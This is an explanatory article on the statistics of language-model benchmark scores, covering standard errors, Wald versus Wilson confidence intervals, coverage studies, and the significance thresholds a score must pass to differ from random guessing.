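# Sample size, Wilson intervals and significance thresholds in language-model benchmarks

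## What a benchmark score measures and why it varies

A benchmark is a test of what a language model can do, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The questions may come from a school mathematics competition, graduate chemistry or the bug reports of an open-source program. Usually each answer is marked right or wrong and the score is the share of right answers, so a model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and companies consider them when choosing which models to deploy.

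Any such score depends partly on chance. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The same 200 questions would often produce a different score on a second run too, because a language model usually generates text partly at random. Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the industry usually prints the highest score in bold, without necessarily testing whether chance could explain the lead.

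### Observed score and true accuracy

A trial is one scored attempt by a model at one question, marked right or wrong. After n trials with k right answers, the observed score is k/n. People usually want to know the model's true accuracy p, the probability that it answers a question of this kind correctly. The observed score can differ from p by chance, just as ten tosses of a fair coin (p = 0.5) give exactly five heads only about one time in four.

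The words "of this kind" imply a much larger population of possible questions, most of which nobody has written. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from that population and aims to estimate the average score over all of it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, describes the aim as measuring skill independent of the "luck of the draw". Benchmark authors rarely draw their questions at random, so the population is an idealisation. Without something like it, though, a score would describe only those 200 questions, and people who quote a score usually mean more than that.

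Miller splits the model's score on each question into two parts. The first is the average score the model would get over infinitely many attempts at the question, perhaps 0.9 for an easy question and 0.2 for a hard one. The second is the random difference between that average and the score on a particular attempt. Both parts make the benchmark score vary by chance, since the benchmark may contain more easy questions than usual, and the model may happen to answer well on a given run.

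### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed score and the true accuracy. To derive it, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average result of a trial is then p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², because the result lies 1 − p above the average with probability p and p below it with probability 1 − p. The expression simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent trials add up, so the number of right answers k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing k by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

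standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trials and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

| Trials (n) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 percentage points | 13.9 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

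The standard error is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.9 it is 60% as large as at 0.5. Because p is unknown, analysts use the observed score instead. For 140 right answers out of 200, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points.

A real case comes from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano solved 76.7% of that year's 30 problems, with a standard error of 7.9 points, and that GPT-5.4 nano solved 40%, with a standard error of 9.1. (The formula above gives 7.7 for the higher score. The software divides by n − 1 instead of n, a correction that matters only in small samples.)

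The formula assumes independent trials, so it doesn't hold when questions share a passage or code repository. The questions can vary in difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12 per question, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Together they make 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) at p = 0.5.

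In Miller's example, averaging K attempts at each question divides the 1/6 by K but leaves the 1/12 unchanged, so the number of questions limits how far repetition can reduce the standard error. The research group Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, for a total of 3,168 attempts per model. If difficulty were spread as in the example, those attempts would give about the same precision as 528 questions asked once each, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Treating all 3,168 attempts as independent would understate the standard error as 0.9 points.

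### Confidence levels

If many groups tested the same model on many benchmarks from the same population, the central limit theorem implies that, for large n, their scores would form a bell curve around p. About 95% of the scores would lie within 1.96 standard errors of p, 99% within 2.576 and 99.9% within 3.291. This multiplier is called z.

The simplest confidence interval, the Wald interval, extends z standard errors above and below the observed score. For 140 right answers out of 200, the 95% interval is 63.6% to 76.4%, the 99% interval is 61.7% to 78.3%, and the 99.9% interval is 59.3% to 80.7%. The confidence level is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval is meant to contain the true value, p. If 1,000 groups each wrote their own 200 questions and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain p. The Wald interval does not always achieve its stated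 confidence level. If a model answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, a problem that the Wilson interval corrects.

Over many uses, about 95% of the intervals this method produces will contain the true accuracy. Any single interval, such as 63.6% to 76.4%, either contains it or doesn't. The most common mistake is to think that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying in that particular interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. For example, if 100 models guess every answer on a long true-or-false test, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and about five of their 95% intervals will miss it. Those five have no chance of containing the true value. Giving a probability for a single interval requires a further assumption about which accuracies were plausible before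 the test. Statisticians call the result a Bayesian credible interval.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) corrects several related errors. Under ideal conditions, 83% of repeat scores will fall inside a 95% interval, not 95%, because the repeat score also varies by chance and the gap between two scores varies more than either score does. Two results can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. An interval is also valid only if every assumption behind it holds. If the answers leaked into a model's training data, for example, the interval will surround the wrong number.

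Training in statistics does not reliably prevent people from misreading confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. More experienced respondents did not do meaningfully better. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's wording, but studies repeatedly found the same difficulty.

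### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A teacher gives a student a true-or-false quiz of ten questions to find out whether the student has learned anything. The null hypothesis is the default explanation being tested, here that the student is guessing and p = 0.5. Guessing can produce 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, of which one has ten right, ten have nine right and 45 have eight right.

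The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is unrelated to the accuracy p. For a student with nine right answers it is 11/1,024, or 1.1%, and for one with eight it is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. These figures include only high scores. A two-sided p-value also includes scores equally far below half, which doubles both figures here.

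A p-value of 1.1% is the probability that a student who guesses would score at least this high, not the probability that the student was guessing. In a very large class where everybody guesses, about one student in 93 will get nine or more right, and all of those students were guessing. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that it is true.

To reach a decision, the teacher fixes a pass mark in advance, say nine. A guesser who passes is a false positive, which happens 1.1% of the time. A student whose true accuracy is 80% passes only 38% of the time and fails the other 62%, and each such failure is a false negative. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a stated size, so this quiz has a power of 38% against a true accuracy of 80%. Lowering the pass mark to eight raises the power to 68%, but guessers then pass 5.5%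 of the time.

With ten questions, the teacher can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. With fifty questions and a pass mark of 34, guessers pass 0.8% of the time, and students with 80% accuracy pass 98.6% of the time.

Lytsy and colleagues trace the two halves of this procedure to different origins. Ronald Fisher used the p-value as a graded measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule, with a threshold fixed beforehand, that would limit how often people made mistakes in the long run. Modern practice mixes the two approaches, which encourages people to treat a missed threshold as proof that there is no effect. But a score of eight when the pass mark is nine is not evidence that a student was guessing. In one set of surveys in the review, 39% of students read non-significant results as "no effect" when shown hypothesis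 tests, compared with 13% when shown confidence intervals.

Researchers often plan studies to have 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. Greenland and colleagues point out that if the effect is real, two such studies will both detect it only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases one study will detect it and the other will not, and readers will probably think that the two disagree.

### How large benchmarks are, and why many are small

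At p = 0.5, a benchmark needs 2,500 questions for a standard error of one percentage point. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, lists on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page 2,500 questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, and 12,000 for MMLU-Pro. Many of the most closely watched benchmarks are far smaller.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Standard error at p = 0.5, one attempt each |
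|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 30 | 9.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | research physics | 40 | 7.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work in a computer terminal | 66 | 6.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate science | 198 | 3.6 points |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | advanced mathematics | 295 | 2.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | 500 | 2.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | longer software tasks | 731 | 1.8 points |
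| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge | 3,000 | 0.9 points |

Some sets are smaller still. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems on which the best model scored 6 out of 10. The standard error of that score is about 15 percentage points. Small sets also carry 70% of the weight in Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability, where six of the nine evaluations have fewer than 150 tasks, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

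Expert labour is one reason some benchmarks are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a test of contract reading with 510 labelled documents. Law students annotated the documents and experienced attorneys reviewed them, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. The problems also need checking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and removed twelve altogether, leaving the 295 in the table and 43 harder ones in a separate Tier 4.

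Quality control also shrinks benchmarks. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that many of the remaining tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training. It stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were also broken, which would leave roughly 500 sound ones.

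Progress in AI has the same effect, since evaluators retire the questions that every model can answer and keep the hard ones. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of a larger set, and the best model on Artificial Analysis' list now scores 96.3% on it. The testing company Vals AI has archived AIME and GPQA Diamond as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish new models.

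Benchmarks also differ in how long they take to run. A model answers a multiple-choice question in seconds, but in one of Artificial Analysis' office-work evaluations, an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) may take up to 500 turns on a single task.

METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, also has to pay for human time. It rates each task by how long a person needs to complete it, and where possible it times people doing the task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. The resulting intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the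 time would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, which is more per band than the whole suite now contains.

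## The Wilson interval for a single score

The Wald interval computes its standard error from the observed score instead of the unknown true accuracy p. This substitution makes little difference for a score such as 140 out of 200. For a score near 0% or 100%, or almost any score on a very small test, the interval can be far too narrow or extend below 0% or above 100%.

### Where the Wald interval breaks

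The Wald interval has zero width after a perfect score. If a model answers 15 out of 15 questions correctly, the interval contains only 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get the same score about one time in five.

If the model gets one of the 15 wrong, the 95% Wald interval runs from 80.7% to 106.0%. The upper limit passes 100% when 1 − p̂ is smaller than z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed score. Squaring both sides and multiplying by n/(1 − p̂) shows that this happens when the number of wrong answers is less than z²p̂, or 3.84p̂ at 95%. On any test of 14 or more questions, the interval therefore extends above 100% whenever a model makes one, two or three mistakes. It likewise extends below 0% when a model gets only one, two or three answers right.

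Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in each of two sets of real results, where some Wald intervals had no width and others extended beyond the possible range. One set came from a 20-question LangChain test in which models had to spell out strings of letters using 26 software tools, one for each letter. The other came from the 15 questions of a 2025 AIME paper.

Cutting the Wald interval off at 100% still leaves its lower limit wrong. For a score of 14 out of 15, Wilson's method gives a lower limit of 70.2%, more than ten points below the Wald limit.

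### Wilson's derivation

Edwin B. Wilson, an American mathematician, published the method in 1927. The Wald formula estimates one standard error and uses it throughout. Wilson instead considered every possible true accuracy in turn and gave each the standard error that would hold if it were the correct one. A candidate p belongs in the interval if the observed score lies within z of its own standard errors:

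|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

For example, suppose a model scores 58% on 200 questions. If its true accuracy were 52%, the standard error would be 3.53 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors would be 6.9 points. The observed score is 6 points away, so 52% is inside the 95% interval. If the true accuracy were 50%, 1.96 standard errors would still be 6.9 points, but the observed score would be 8 points away, so 50% is outside the interval.

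Each of these checks is a hypothesis test with p as the null hypothesis. Statisticians call it a score test, using "score" in a technical sense unrelated to exam marks. The Wilson interval is the set of accuracies that the test would not reject, so an evaluator can tell whether a result differs from guessing by checking whether the interval contains the chance level.

Nobody needs to try the candidates one by one, because the two ends of the interval are the solutions of a quadratic equation. Squaring both sides of the condition gives

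(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

and collecting the powers of p gives

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is zero or negative only between its two roots. The standard formula for a quadratic gives those roots, and after some cancelling under the square root they are

limits = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

When n is very large, the terms in z²/n and z²/n² become negligible and the Wilson formula reduces to the Wald formula. When n is small, these terms correct both of the Wald interval's visible faults. The Wilson interval cannot go below 0% or above 100%, because p(1 − p) is negative there and a square cannot be less than a negative number. It also always has some width, even when p̂ is 100%, because candidates slightly below 100% have standard errors above zero and some of them lie within z standard errors of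 p̂.

### The pull towards 50%

The observed score is usually not in the middle of a Wilson interval. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write the midpoint as a weighted average of the observed score and one half:

midpoint = p̂ × n/(n + z²) + ½ × z²/(n + z²)

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the score the model would have if it had answered z² more questions, half of them right and half wrong. At 95% confidence, z² is 3.84, so this is roughly the same as adding two right answers and two wrong ones. The midpoint is a weighted average of the observed score and one half, and the weight on one half falls from 28% with 10 questions to 1.9% with 200.

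The Wilson interval shifts toward 50% because the standard error is largest at p = 0.5. Candidate values of p nearer to 50% produce more scattered scores, so they can be further from the observed score and still be compatible with it. The shift does not depend on an assumption that models tend to be mediocre. The reported score remains p̂, and only the interval around it shifts.

Because of this shift, a Wilson interval can be more reliable than a Wald interval without being wider. Agresti and Coull show that the Wilson interval is always narrower when the observed score is between 15% and 85%, whatever the number of trials and the confidence level. In that range, the Wald interval's main problem is where it is centered.

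### A worked example: 116 right answers out of 200

For 116 right answers out of 200, p̂ is 0.58. At 95% confidence z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84. The parts of the formula are:

- p̂ + z²/(2n) = 0.58 + 3.84/400 = 0.5896
- p̂(1 − p̂)/n = 0.2436/200 = 0.001218
- z²/(4n²) = 3.84/160,000 = 0.000024
- z × √(0.001218 + 0.000024) = 1.96 × 0.03524 = 0.0691
- 1 + z²/n = 1.0192

The lower limit is (0.5896 − 0.0691)/1.0192, or 51.1%, and the upper limit is (0.5896 + 0.0691)/1.0192, or 64.6%.

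Substituting the limits into Wilson's condition confirms them. If the true accuracy were 51.1%, the standard error would be 3.53 points, and 1.96 times that is 6.9 points, the distance from 51.1% to 58%. If the true accuracy were 64.6%, the standard error would be 3.38 points, and 1.96 times that is 6.6 points, the distance from 64.6% to 58%. The interval extends slightly further down than up because 51.1% is closer to 50%, where the standard error is largest.

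At 99% confidence, z is 2.576 and z² is 6.63, and the same steps give an interval of 48.9% to 66.6%. On a test with two equally likely answers to each question, the expected score from guessing is 50%, which falls inside this interval but outside the 95% interval.

The Wald intervals for this score are 51.2% to 64.8% at 95% and 49.0% to 67.0% at 99%. Their endpoints differ from Wilson's by less than half a percentage point, so with 200 questions and a score this close to 50%, the choice of method hardly matters.

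### Scores of zero and scores near 100%

When a model gets nothing right, Wilson's condition becomes p ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and dividing by p leaves p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n, which rearranges to

p ≤ z²/(n + z²)

For a score of 0 out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.84/203.84, or 1.9%. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is 3.2%. The Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Evaluators often want a score of zero, for example when they test whether a model will carry out a forbidden request. If the model refuses 200 times out of 200, the Wilson interval for its compliance rate still extends to 1.9%. At that rate, a system receiving a million such requests would comply with nearly 19,000 of them. Evaluators need 381 trials with no compliance to bring the upper limit below 1%, and 3,838 to bring it below 0.1%.

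The Wilson interval for a perfect score mirrors the interval for a score of zero. At 95% confidence, it runs from 88.6% to 100% for 30 out of 30, and from 79.6% to 100% for 15 out of 15.

Suppose a model answers 49 of 50 difficult questions correctly. The score is 98% and the 95% Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6%, which extends 8.5 points below the score and only 1.6 above. The Wald interval is 94.1% to 101.9%. Its lower limit implies that the model fails on at most about one such question in 17, but the result is compatible with one in ten.

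The Wilson interval does not account for errors in the answer key. If a faulty key marked one of the 49 right answers as wrong, the score would be 48 out of 50 and the interval would be 86.5% to 98.9%.

### Clopper-Pearson, bootstrap and Beta-Bernoulli intervals

Wilson's method still uses a bell curve to approximate the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of right answers. The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. At 95%, its lower limit is the true accuracy at which a model would score at least as high as observed 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true accuracy at which a model would score as low or lower 2.5% of the time. For a score of 0 out of 200, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 1.8%.

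Statisticians call Clopper-Pearson an "exact" interval because its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level. Its coverage is usually higher than stated, which makes the interval wider than necessary. A test with n questions has only n + 1 possible scores, and so only n + 1 possible intervals. No rule for choosing those intervals can give exactly 95% coverage at every true accuracy, so a rule whose coverage never falls below 95% must exceed it at most accuracies. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians have often judged exact intervals too conservative, but that practitioners still use them widely.

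The bootstrap uses resampling instead of a formula. A computer draws n marks at random from the n observed marks, putting each one back before the next draw, and records the score. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded scores form the interval. The method is popular because it works for many statistics that have no simple formula. For right-or-wrong marks, though, it has the same flaw as the Wald interval, because drawing from the observed marks simulates a model whose true accuracy is exactly p̂. If all the marks are the same, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

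The Beta-Bernoulli interval is a Bayesian credible interval. It usually starts by assuming that all accuracies from 0% to 100% were equally likely before the test. After k right answers in n trials, Bayes' rule turns this into a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. The distribution's mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so this method also pulls the estimate towards 50%, as if one right answer and one wrong answer had been added to the results.

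| Method (95%) | 116 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 49 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 51.2% to 64.8% | 0% to 0% | 94.1% to 101.9% |
| Bootstrap | 51.0% to 65.0% | 0% to 0% | 94.0% to 100% |
| Wilson | 51.1% to 64.6% | 0% to 1.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 51.1% to 64.6% | 0.01% to 1.8% | 89.6% to 99.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 50.8% to 64.9% | 0% to 1.8% | 89.4% to 99.9% |

All five methods give nearly the same interval for 116 out of 200. For the other two scores, the Wald and bootstrap intervals differ sharply from the rest. The Beta-Bernoulli interval for 0 out of 200 excludes 0% because it cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end, even when the score gives no reason to rule out the lowest values.

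### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

Odd-looking intervals are rare on large tests, so coverage is a more general way to compare methods. For a given true accuracy and number of questions, coverage is the total probability of all the scores whose intervals contain that accuracy, and it can be calculated exactly.

Agresti and Coull did this for 95% intervals and averaged the results over all true accuracies from 0% to 100%.

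| Questions | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

With 30 questions, the size of an AIME benchmark, the 95% Wald interval misses the true accuracy 12.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The average also hides how erratic the Wald interval's coverage is. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that coverage can drop suddenly as the test gets longer. At a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 questions and 91.9% with 40. With 100 questions, coverage is 95.2% if the true accuracy is 10.6% and 91.1% if the true accuracy is 10.7%.

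Their most extreme example has a true accuracy of 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly with the number of questions until it reaches 94.5% at 591, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval for exactly one right answer extends up to 0.5006% with 591 questions, which just includes the true accuracy, but only up to 0.4997% with 592, which excludes it. A model with this accuracy gets exactly one answer right about 15% of the time, so coverage drops by 15 points. By symmetry, the same figures apply to a model with a true accuracy of 99.5% that makes exactly one mistake, so the problem could arise on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved.

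Textbooks usually warn readers about small samples, but Brown and colleagues collected the rules from 11 popular texts and found them inadequate. A common rule allows the Wald interval if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter versions. With 40 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, both are 20, but coverage is only 91.9%. Raising the confidence level doesn't fix this. With 20 questions, the 99% Wald interval has an average coverage of 88.3%, and with 45 or fewer, its coverage is below 99% at every true accuracy.

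Agresti and Coull found that the coverage of the 95% Wilson interval also drops well below 95% in two narrow ranges of true accuracy, one near 0% and one near 100%. With 10 questions, the lowest coverage is 83.5%, at true accuracies of 1.8% and 98.2%. With 100 questions, it is 83.8%, at about 0.2% and 99.8%. Adding questions moves these ranges closer to 0% and 100% but barely reduces the drop. For 99% intervals, the lowest coverage approaches 88.9% as the number of questions grows.

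For a score of 49 out of 50, for example, the Wilson interval's upper limit is 99.6%. A model with a true accuracy of 99.7% would make at least one mistake in 50 questions about 14% of the time, and every time it did, the interval would exclude its true accuracy. Brown and colleagues offer a correction for scores within two or three answers of zero or a perfect score. For 49 out of 50, it raises the upper limit to 99.9%, the same as the Clopper-Pearson limit.

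With 100 questions, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible true accuracies and between 93% and 97% for 96.8% of them. Clopper-Pearson's coverage is usually above 95%, and it falls between 93% and 97% for 83% of possible true accuracies. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use a 95% interval expect it to be right 95% of the time on average over many problems, and by that standard Wilson's is better. Clopper-Pearson suits someone who needs at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy, for instance because a model's failure rate is likely to be tiny and underestimating it would be harmful.

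Agresti and Coull also proposed a shortcut for teaching, which adds two right answers and two wrong ones to the results and then applies the Wald formula. For 116 out of 200, the shortcut treats the result as 118 out of 204, and the interval matches Wilson's at 51.1% to 64.6%. With more than 10 questions, its coverage never falls below 92%. The interval can still extend below 0% or above 100%, and for 49 out of 50 it runs from 88.3% to 100.6%.

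Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for tests of 40 questions or fewer. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval much like the Beta-Bernoulli one, but its starting assumption gives slightly more weight to accuracies near 0% and 100%. Above 40 questions, they find little difference between these two and a general version of the Agresti-Coull shortcut, and prefer the shortcut for its simplicity. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. In a later paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) compared the expected lengths of five intervals and found that the Agresti-Coull interval is always the longest, a minor drawback.

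### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Statisticians had settled on this advice long before anyone tested language models, but work on model evaluation has not always followed it. Miller recommends using the central limit theorem for evaluations, which for a single score gives the Wald interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The theorem holds when an evaluation has many questions and its scores have finite variance, as they do on any benchmark with a minimum and maximum score. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

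Miller's approach is more general than Wilson's formula, which applies only to answers marked right or wrong, because only then does the average determine the variance. Many evaluations give partial credit, and for those Miller computes the standard error from the spread of the marks. The same framework covers questions that come in related groups and comparisons between two models. Miller suggests reporting the standard error in brackets beside each score, which also lets readers use it in their own calculations.

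Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that the number of questions is usually large enough. They tested this by simulating evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then computed intervals by each method at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh random numbers, and this coverage barely changed.

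With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as intended. Agresti and Coull had calculated a similar figure, 92.2%, 27 years earlier. Bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples also fell well short of their stated coverage, while Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals stayed close to theirs even on the smallest tests.

The simulation's design favours the Beta-Bernoulli interval because it drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, exactly as that interval assumes, which makes the interval's average coverage correct by construction. The accuracies of real models are not spread evenly, and a developer usually has some idea whether a score will be high or low. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew true accuracies from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%. The Beta-Bernoulli interval became too wide on small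 tests, but the problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. They found much the same pattern when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%. The Wilson interval assumes nothing about where true accuracies tend to lie, so its good result is harder to attribute to the design.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the central limit theorem works well enough when its conditions hold, but they argue that other methods are a safer default. Whether n is large enough depends on the true accuracy, which the evaluator does not know in advance. The alternatives are just as easy to compute, do no worse on large benchmarks and do much better on small ones. SciPy, a standard scientific library for Python, already includes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues put "a few hundred" in their title to avoid suggesting an exact number of questions above which the Wald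 interval becomes safe, and the sudden fall at 592 questions supports that choice.

For a single score marked right or wrong, the case for the Wilson interval over the Wald interval is convincing, but the choice quickly matters less as benchmarks grow. Miller's examples include HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, and MATH, with 5,000. For 137 right answers on HumanEval, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, which is 0.8 points lower at each end. For a score of 65.5% on MATH, the two differ by about a hundredth of a point. On either benchmark, dependence between questions could make both intervals too narrow by far more than these differences.

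### Recommendations for fewer than 100 items

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on small evaluations. For answers marked right or wrong, the simulations used 12 fixed true accuracies from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated evaluations for each combination of accuracy and evaluation size. Seven of the 12 accuracies lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, so the design heavily penalizes methods that fail near those extremes.

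| 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | 15 questions | 30 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 94.4% | 94.7% |

Coverage for the Wald and bootstrap intervals falls as low as 16.6% because both have zero width when a model gets a perfect score. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets 15 out of 15 questions right 74% of the time, and each time both intervals run from 100% to 100% and exclude the true accuracy.

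Arawjo also drew small random samples from real models' results on full-size benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true accuracy. The gap narrowed, but the Wald and bootstrap intervals still fell short of 95% coverage. Wilson intervals contained the full-benchmark score 95.8% of the time, bootstrap intervals 91.0% and Wald intervals 90.6%.

For single right-or-wrong scores on 10 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and strongly advises against the bootstrap. The Jeffreys interval did slightly better on a measure that combines width with a penalty for missing the true value, but Arawjo chose Wilson partly to keep to non-Bayesian methods throughout. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage in the simulation, 90.8%, slightly overstates its worst-case coverage, because the most extreme accuracies simulated, 2% and 98%, lie just outside the narrow ranges where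 Agresti and Coull found coverage below 84%.

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, automatically applies the Wilson interval to such scores, including those on more than 100 items. It reports no statistics for scores on fewer than 15 items. The formula would still give an interval for those scores, but it would be very wide. For 5 right answers out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 23.7% to 76.3%.

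## When a score differs from guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random has an expected score equal to the chance level, c, which is 50% with two equally likely options and 25% with four. To show that a model is doing more than guessing, an evaluator needs a score further from c than random guessing would plausibly produce.

### The threshold formula

A score differs significantly from guessing if its Wilson interval excludes c, and an evaluator can check this without working out the interval. With c as the candidate accuracy and p̂ as the observed score, Wilson's condition is

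|p̂ − c| ≤ z√(c(1 − c)/n)

The interval therefore excludes the chance level exactly when the score lies more than z√(c(1 − c)/n) from c. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the model's answers, so an evaluator can calculate the significance threshold before running the test:

significance threshold = c + z√(c(1 − c)/n)

With 200 two-option questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.54 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the threshold is 1.96 standard errors above 50%, or 56.9%. The table gives the threshold for other cases and, in brackets, the smallest number of right answers that exceeds it.

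| Questions | Chance level | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 59.8% (60) | 62.9% (63) | 66.5% (67) |
| 200 | 50% | 56.9% (114) | 59.1% (119) | 61.6% (124) |
| 300 | 50% | 55.7% (167) | 57.4% (173) | 59.5% (179) |
| 500 | 50% | 54.4% (272) | 55.8% (279) | 57.4% (287) |
| 100 | 25% | 33.5% (34) | 36.2% (37) | 39.2% (40) |
| 200 | 25% | 31.0% (63) | 32.9% (66) | 35.1% (71) |
| 300 | 25% | 29.9% (90) | 31.4% (95) | 33.2% (100) |
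| 500 | 25% | 28.8% (144) | 30.0% (150) | 31.4% (157) |

(With 200 four-option questions, 62 right answers is 31.0%, but it misses the 95% threshold by about a thousandth of a percentage point.)

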